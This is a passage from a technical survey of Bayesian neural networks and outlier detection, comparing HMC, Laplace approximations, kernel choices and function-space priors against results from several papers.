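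Matching the reference more closely can also mean lower accuracy when the reference makes many mistakes. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, HMC was right only 70.9% of the time, about as often as a single ordinary network. The sampler with cyclical steps agreed with HMC most often, on 80.9% of the images, and was right on 76.4%. Plain SGLD agreed with HMC on 78.0% but was right on 78.8%.

For outlier detection, Izmailov and colleagues used confidence as the score for HMC and the ensemble, and compared both with two specialised detectors. ODIN, from Liang and colleagues, rescales the class scores and slightly alters each input to separate outliers more clearly. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an input's features lie from those of each training class.

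| Outliers | HMC | Ensemble | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.882 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.881 | 0.853 | 0.967 | 0.991 |

With confidence as the score, HMC's near-exact posterior beat the ensemble at detecting outliers by less than half a point of AUC on CIFAR-100 and by nearly three points on house numbers. Both specialised detectors did far better than HMC on house numbers, although neither tries to approximate a posterior. Izmailov and colleagues did not report the AUC of disagreement, which uses the spread of the samples more directly. They also reported no outlier AUC for the mean-field Gaussian, so their results show that it was further from HMC than the ensemble was, but not whether that made it worse at finding outliers.

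## Why an exact posterior can still be confident on outliers

Even HMC's near-exact posterior was far worse at detecting house numbers than a method that measures distances between features. Better sampling is unlikely to close that gap, so much of the cause probably lies in the model and the score. In a Gaussian process, the posterior variance at an input is the prior variance minus a reduction due to the training data. An outlier can therefore have a small posterior variance because its prior variance was small, or because its output is strongly correlated under the prior with the outputs at the training inputs.

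D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, illustrate this with a model that contains only two functions, which differ at every input. Once the data rule out one function, only the other remains, so the posterior is certain everywhere, including at inputs unlike any training example. This happens even though the inference is exact and the model is correct. They object to the practice of reporting outlier AUC for each new approximation, because it is evidence of the approximation's quality only if the exact posterior is known to be a good detector.

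### Small inputs and small variances

The two-weight regression has this weakness too. Its exact posterior had an outlier AUC of 1 only because the outlier was $(1,-1)$, where the function variance is 3.8. In a given direction, this variance is proportional to the square of the input's length, so at $(0.1,-0.1)$ it is 0.038. This is well below the variance of 0.2 at the ordinary input $(1,1)$, so the exact posterior has an AUC of 0 for this outlier.

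A different prior removes the problem. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel depends only on the distance between two inputs:

$$k(x,x')=s^2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2l^2}\right).$$

The length scale $l$ sets how quickly the outputs at two inputs become unrelated as the inputs move apart. The table uses $s^2=3.8$ and $l=1$, with the same nine examples at $(1,1)$.

| Input | Function variance, linear kernel | Function variance, RBF kernel |
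|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$, ordinary | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| $(1,-1)$, outlier | 3.8 | 3.73 |
| $(0.1,-0.1)$, outlier | 0.038 | 3.32 |

Under the RBF kernel, every input has the same prior variance, and a training example reduces the variance only for nearby inputs. D'Angelo and Henning compare this with kernel density estimation, which estimates how common an input is by adding up bumps centered on the training inputs. The posterior variance is roughly a constant minus such an estimate, so a high variance indicates a rare input.

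This reading does not hold for the kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network. Its prior variance grows with the length of the input, and its covariance depends on the angle between inputs as well as the distance between them. Finite ReLU networks behave similarly. In a network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number $\delta$ multiplies the output by $\delta$, so scaling an outlier to a tenth of its length cuts its function variance to a hundredth under any posterior. Adding biases weakens this effect.

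### Network kernels against a distance-based kernel

D'Angelo and Henning drew 20 training points from two clusters in the plane and ran exact Gaussian process regression. With the RBF kernel, uncertainty was low around the clusters and high elsewhere. With the kernel of an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network, uncertainty followed the data much less closely. HMC on ReLU networks of moderate width gave similar results, so infinite width was not the cause. On a second dataset of 50 points on two concentric rings, the ReLU networks were not uncertain in the centre or between the rings, where a good outlier detector should be.

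Changing the architecture can fix this in low dimensions. Hidden units with a cosine activation give a kernel close to the RBF kernel, and their uncertainty looked nearly the same as the RBF kernel's. Radial basis function units also worked, although their uncertainty faded far from the origin. The prior variance of the weights also matters. In a one-dimensional regression, D'Angelo and Henning gave the same network two priors, one whose variance shrinks as the layer gets wider and one whose variance does not. Both fitted the data well, but their uncertainty away from the data was very different.

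The results are different for images. They trained on 1,000 images of two digits at a time, treated the labels as $-1$ and $1$ to keep inference exact, and used the function's standard deviation as the outlier score. The outliers were images of the other eight digits or of clothing. The table gives averages over five pairs of digits.

| Kernel | Test accuracy | AUC, other digits | AUC, clothing |
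|---|---|---|---|
| RBF, $l=1$ | 99.35% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| RBF, $l=5$ | 99.45% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| RBF, $l=10$ | 99.42% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| ReLU network, one layer | 98.86% | 0.884 | 0.995 |
| Cosine network, weight variance 10 | 99.48% | 0.885 | 0.988 |

The AUCs on other digits varied by about 0.06 between pairs, so the kernels are indistinguishable on them, except that the RBF kernel with the shortest length scale looks worse. On clothing, the ReLU kernel beat the RBF kernel at every length scale. The abstract's claim that the kernels of common architectures are "unsuited for OOD detection" is too strong for these results. But we have no reason to expect the ReLU kernel to do as well on other outliers. Its high AUC on clothing may come partly from the prior, since pictures of clothing have more bright pixels than digits and the prior variance grows with the norm of the input. D'Angelo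 and Henning did not test this explanation, but a detector that relied on this effect would miss faint outliers.

The RBF kernel works badly on images because Euclidean distance is a poor measure of their similarity. Some pictures of clothing lie closer to a training digit than some test digits do. A short length scale therefore leaves the model uncertain about those test digits, a long one makes it certain about the clothing, and no length scale avoids both errors.

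D'Angelo and Henning suggest checking a model by sampling inputs from the regions where it is most certain, since a finite list of outlier datasets cannot cover every input that is not a digit. If low uncertainty indicates an ordinary input, the samples should look like training data. They examined planes through image space for the ReLU kernel and found that the points of lowest uncertainty barely looked like digits.

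### Knowledge that reaches beyond the data

Prior knowledge that improves predictions can also remove the uncertainty used to detect outliers. D'Angelo and Henning compared the RBF kernel with a periodic one on 35 noisy points from a sine curve between 0 and 12.5. The periodic kernel lowered the mean squared test error from 0.029 to 0.014 and raised the log evidence by about 4 nats, so someone using standard model selection would choose it.

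Under a periodic kernel with the right period, shifting an input by one period leaves its function variance exactly the same, even if the shift moves it outside the training data. The training interval covers about two periods, so outliers spread evenly over the next two would give an AUC of about 0.5. The model's confidence beyond 12.5 is justified if the curve keeps repeating, but if the pattern stops there, the predictions are wrong and the exact posterior variance still does not rise.

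More generally, a prior concentrated on fewer functions tends to generalise better when it is right, but leaves fewer functions that differ away from the data. D'Angelo and Henning support this with a bound on generalisation error that is lower when the posterior is closer to its prior. They give an argument and an example, but do not prove that generalisation and outlier detection must conflict. The trade-off is hardly visible in their image experiments, where the most accurate kernel in the table also had AUCs close to the best.

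### Input directions missing from the training data

Leaving the prior's uncertainty in place can also reduce accuracy on corrupted images. On the most severely pixelated CIFAR-10 images, HMC was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for an ordinary network, although HMC was more accurate on clean images. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) traces failures like this to weights that the training data don't constrain.

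The corner pixels of MNIST digits are always black. A first-layer weight attached to such a pixel is always multiplied by zero, so the likelihood does not depend on it. If the prior treats that weight as independent of the others, its posterior equals its prior. In an ordinary network, weight decay drives the weight to zero during training. In the Bayesian network, each posterior sample gives the weight a random value, which harms predictions only when a test image has a bright corner.

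Suppose a ReLU unit receives 1 from the rest of the image and $wc$ from a corner pixel of brightness $c$, where $w$ has a standard normal posterior. Its average output is 1 when $c=0$ and about 4.5 when $c=10$, because the ReLU sets negative inputs to zero and keeps positive ones. In the ordinary network, $w=0$ and the output stays at 1. In a linear model, the random contributions would average out, so the variance of the prediction would grow but its mean would not change, as in the two-weight regression at $(1,-1)$.

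A pixel that is always black is the simplest case. Izmailov and colleagues prove that if all training inputs satisfy a linear equation $\sum_j c_jx_j=c_0$, the matching combination of first-layer weights and bias keeps its prior distribution in the posterior, given independent normal priors of equal variance. The same holds for a convolutional layer if all the small image patches its filters see satisfy such an equation. Noise breaks these equations, and in the experiments it did much more damage than shifting the image, which mostly preserves them.

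The table compares test accuracy on MNIST for fully connected networks.

| Test images | Ordinary network | Mean-field Gaussian | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Changed scale | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Changed brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripes | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Edges only | 68% | 70% | 63.3% |

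The mean-field Gaussian was at least as accurate as HMC on every kind of corruption, though on motion blur the difference was only ten images. Izmailov and colleagues attribute this to the mean-field Gaussian's inability to represent the posterior. Independent weights cannot keep the prior's full spread along the missing direction unless that direction lines up with a single weight. The same inability that ruined outlier detection in the two-weight regression protects accuracy here. This explanation is incomplete, because black corner pixels do line up with single weights, and the best mean-field Gaussian would reproduce the prior there. The fitted one may not have reached that optimum.

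Very small training sets leave more directions unconstrained. With 50 training digits, HMC classified 53.4% of test images correctly, compared with 66.4% for an ordinary network. With 1,000 digits, both reached about 90%.

None of this is overconfidence on outliers. Random weights on unfamiliar pixels should make the sampled networks disagree, and a detector can use that disagreement to identify outliers. However, the paper reports no outlier AUC. The authors reply that a good model should not become so uncertain about an image that is still easy to recognise.

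They therefore propose a prior, called EmpCov, that gives the first-layer weights little variance in directions where the training inputs do not vary:

$$p(w)=\mathcal N(0,\ \alpha\Sigma_x+\epsilon I),$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and $\epsilon$ is small. On MNIST with Gaussian noise, this raised the accuracy of a convolutional network from 32.7% to 58.3%. It helped little with fog or brightness, which shift the average pixel value, so the authors designed a second prior that keeps the sum of each filter's weights near zero. On CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, the Bayesian network with EmpCov still did worse than an ordinary one.

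EmpCov needs only the training inputs, but it assumes that unseen directions don't matter. In a linear regression, this can give outliers a lower variance than the training inputs. Suppose there are ten training examples, five at $(1,1)$ and five at $(-1,-1)$, so that the inputs average to zero, and $\alpha$ is chosen to keep the prior variance of 1.9 along that line. With noise variance 1.9 and $\epsilon=0.01$, the exact function variance is 0.18 at $(1,1)$ but 0.02 at the outlier $(1,-1)$. The AUC for detecting the outlier by its variance therefore falls from 1 under the original prior to 0.

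### Confidence far from the data

A single ReLU network provably becomes highly confident far from the data in almost every direction. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each. As $\delta$ increases, the scaled input $\delta x$ eventually enters a region that it never leaves. Within that region, the class scores change linearly with $\delta$, so the gap between the highest score and the others keeps growing and the top class's probability tends to 1. The theorem requires only that no two classes have identical slopes in any region. For example, if the scores of two classes differ by $0.1\delta$, the confidence is 52% at $\delta=1$ and 99.995% at $\delta=100$.

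Averaging over weights can prevent this, because sampled networks that are each certain may favour different classes. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, work out how much it helps for two classes. Let $\phi(x)$ be the values entering the last layer, and give that layer's weights a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. A standard approximation to the averaged probability is

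$$p(y=1\mid x)\approx\sigma(z),\qquad z=\frac{\mu^\top\phi(x)}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\,\phi(x)^\top\Sigma\,\phi(x)}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. For large $\delta$, the numerator and the denominator both grow in proportion to $\delta$, so $z$ settles at a finite value:

$$\lim_{\delta\to\infty}\sigma(|z(\delta x)|)\le\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right).$$

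Here $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest variance that $q$ has in any direction. A similar bound holds if the weights in all layers have a normal distribution and the network is approximated linearly around its mean weights. The proof does not require the distribution to be close to the posterior, so the result also applies to a mean-field Gaussian. If the lower layers have no biases, the confidence stays below its limit from some finite $\delta$ onwards. If the mean weights come from ordinary training, accuracy stays the same because the decision boundary does not move.

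A limit below 1 may still be very close to 1. With $\|\mu\|=1$, the bound is 83% if the smallest variance is 1, and above 99.9999% if it is 0.01. The smallest variance is in the direction that the data determine best. More training data usually shrink it, which raises the bound and makes the guarantee weaker.

The theorem also implies little about nearby outliers, because it describes what happens as $\delta$ grows without limit, whereas a letter or a house number has pixels in the same range as the training images. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that a limited input range also rules out arbitrarily high confidence. The table gives AUCs for Laplace approximations on both nearby and distant outliers. The networks had ten classes, a case for which Kristiadi and colleagues had no theorem.

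| Training data | Outliers | Ordinary network | Laplace, last layer | Laplace, diagonal | Laplace, Kronecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.958 | 0.964 | 0.955 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN scenes | 0.919 | 0.927 | 0.928 | 0.922 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise × 2,000 | 0.109 | 1.000 | 0.896 | 0.876 |
| MNIST | EMNIST characters | 0.892 | 0.920 | 0.877 | 0.896 |
| MNIST | Clothing | 0.974 | 0.982 | 0.963 | 0.986 |
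| MNIST | Noise × 2,000 | 0.001 | 0.096 | 0.537 | 0.973 |

The ordinary networks completely failed to detect noise multiplied by 2,000, while most of the Laplace approximations detected it well. On real images, no Laplace approximation gained more than three points, and some lost a little. The last-layer version failed even on distant noise when trained on MNIST, with an average confidence of 99.9%.

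These results also depend on some advance knowledge of outliers. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the prior variance after training, to give high confidence on held-out ordinary images and high entropy on uniform noise. Ordinary validation data would not have been enough, since they provide little information about the network's behaviour far from the training data. A larger prior variance lowers confidence on distant inputs, but also on ordinary ones.

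During training, Hein and colleagues penalise confidence on noise images. They search around each image for the point where the network is most confident and apply the penalty there, so that it covers a neighbourhood as well as the sampled images. This reduces confidence far from the data without using a distribution over weights.

Replacing the last layer with a Gaussian process gave mixed results. When trained on CIFAR-10, this network detected house numbers as outliers with an AUC of 0.986, higher than any Laplace approximation in the table. When it was trained on CIFAR-100, its AUC on house numbers was 0.631, compared with 0.804 for the last-layer Laplace approximation.

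### Changing the prior over weights

The usual normal prior with equal variances is used mainly for convenience, so a more realistic prior might improve outlier detection as well as accuracy. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) looked for one by examining the weights of networks trained with SGD. In fully connected networks, very large weights were more common than they would be under a normal distribution. In convolutional networks, neighbouring weights within a filter were strongly correlated.

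They then sampled the posteriors of fully connected networks under priors with heavier tails. The test error and NLL improved in nearly every case, and cooling the posterior no longer helped, but outlier detection did not improve. Networks trained on MNIST detected pictures of clothing about as well as before, and networks trained on the clothing pictures became worse at detecting outliers. A prior that better describes trained weights evidently need not be a better prior for the function away from the data. Izmailov and colleagues also tried heavy-tailed priors, and none made HMC robust to noise, fog and changes in brightness.

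### Setting the prior on functions

A more direct approach states the prior in terms of the function itself. Sun and colleagues proposed functional variational inference in 2019. It changes the ELBO to

$$\mathbb E_q[\log p(D\mid f)]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(f)\,\|\,p(f)\big),$$

where $p(f)$ can be a Gaussian process with any kernel. The network's weights still define $q$, but the penalty applies to the functions they produce. Two settings of the weights that differ only in the order of the hidden units count as the same function. A computer cannot compare functions at every input, so training compares their values at a finite set of points, some of them away from the training data.

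Choosing those points introduces knowledge about outliers. D'Angelo and Henning observe that all methods of this kind must impose the prior on a region chosen in advance. For example, the ridgelet prior of Matsubara and colleagues is a weight prior chosen to imitate a given Gaussian process. With it, a tanh network with 3,000 hidden units followed the target inside the chosen region but not outside it. Covering a region is easy for a one-dimensional input but infeasible for images, because even with two brightness levels per pixel, there are about $10^{236}$ possible images the size of an MNIST digit. D'Angelo and Henning therefore compare choosing the region to training on known outliers.

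Hafner and colleagues' noise-contrastive priors (2018) make that choice explicit. The method adds noise to the training inputs and trains the network to give broad predictions for the noisy copies. It needs no real outliers, but it does need a guess about how far they lie from the training data. Too little noise makes the model uncertain about ordinary inputs, and with too much, nothing raises the uncertainty in the gap between the data and the noisy copies.

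The functional objective also has a mathematical defect. *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* (Burt, Ober et al., 2020) proves that the KL divergence is not a sensible objective if the prior is a non-degenerate Gaussian process and $q$ contains only well-behaved parametric models, such as neural networks. For example, a finite ReLU network with normally distributed weights has some chance of having no kink between three equally spaced inputs, in which case the middle output is exactly the average of the other two. Under an RBF prior, this has probability zero. The KL divergence is infinite whenever $q$ gives positive probability to an event that has zero probability under the prior, so it is infinite for every setting of $q$. An estimate from a finite number of samples may still look reasonable, and the predictions may be good, but neither shows that training has approximated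 the posterior.

Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, avoid the problem by obtaining the prior and $q$ from the same network with different distributions over its weights. Turning weights into functions can only discard information, so

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(f)\,\|\,p(f)\big)\le\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big),$$

and the right side is finite for two normal distributions with positive variances. The price is that the prior can contain only functions this network can represent. An RBF prior is then out of reach for a finite ReLU network, and any distance-based behaviour has to come from the architecture, as it did with the cosine units.

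*Regularized KL-Divergence for Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian neural networks* (2024) keeps the Gaussian process prior and replaces the divergence with a version that stays finite. A simple way to keep it finite is to add a small independent variance $\gamma$ to every output under both distributions. Suppose $q$ contains only straight lines $f(x)=wx$ with a standard normal slope, while the prior gives $f(1)$ and $f(2)$ independent standard normal distributions. Without the added variance, the divergence is infinite because $f(2)$ is always twice $f(1)$ under $q$. With $\gamma=0.01$ it is 3.0 nats, and with $\gamma=0.0001$ it is 5.3. The objective is now finite, but its value depends on $\gamma$, and so does the balance between fitting the data and staying uncertain elsewhere.
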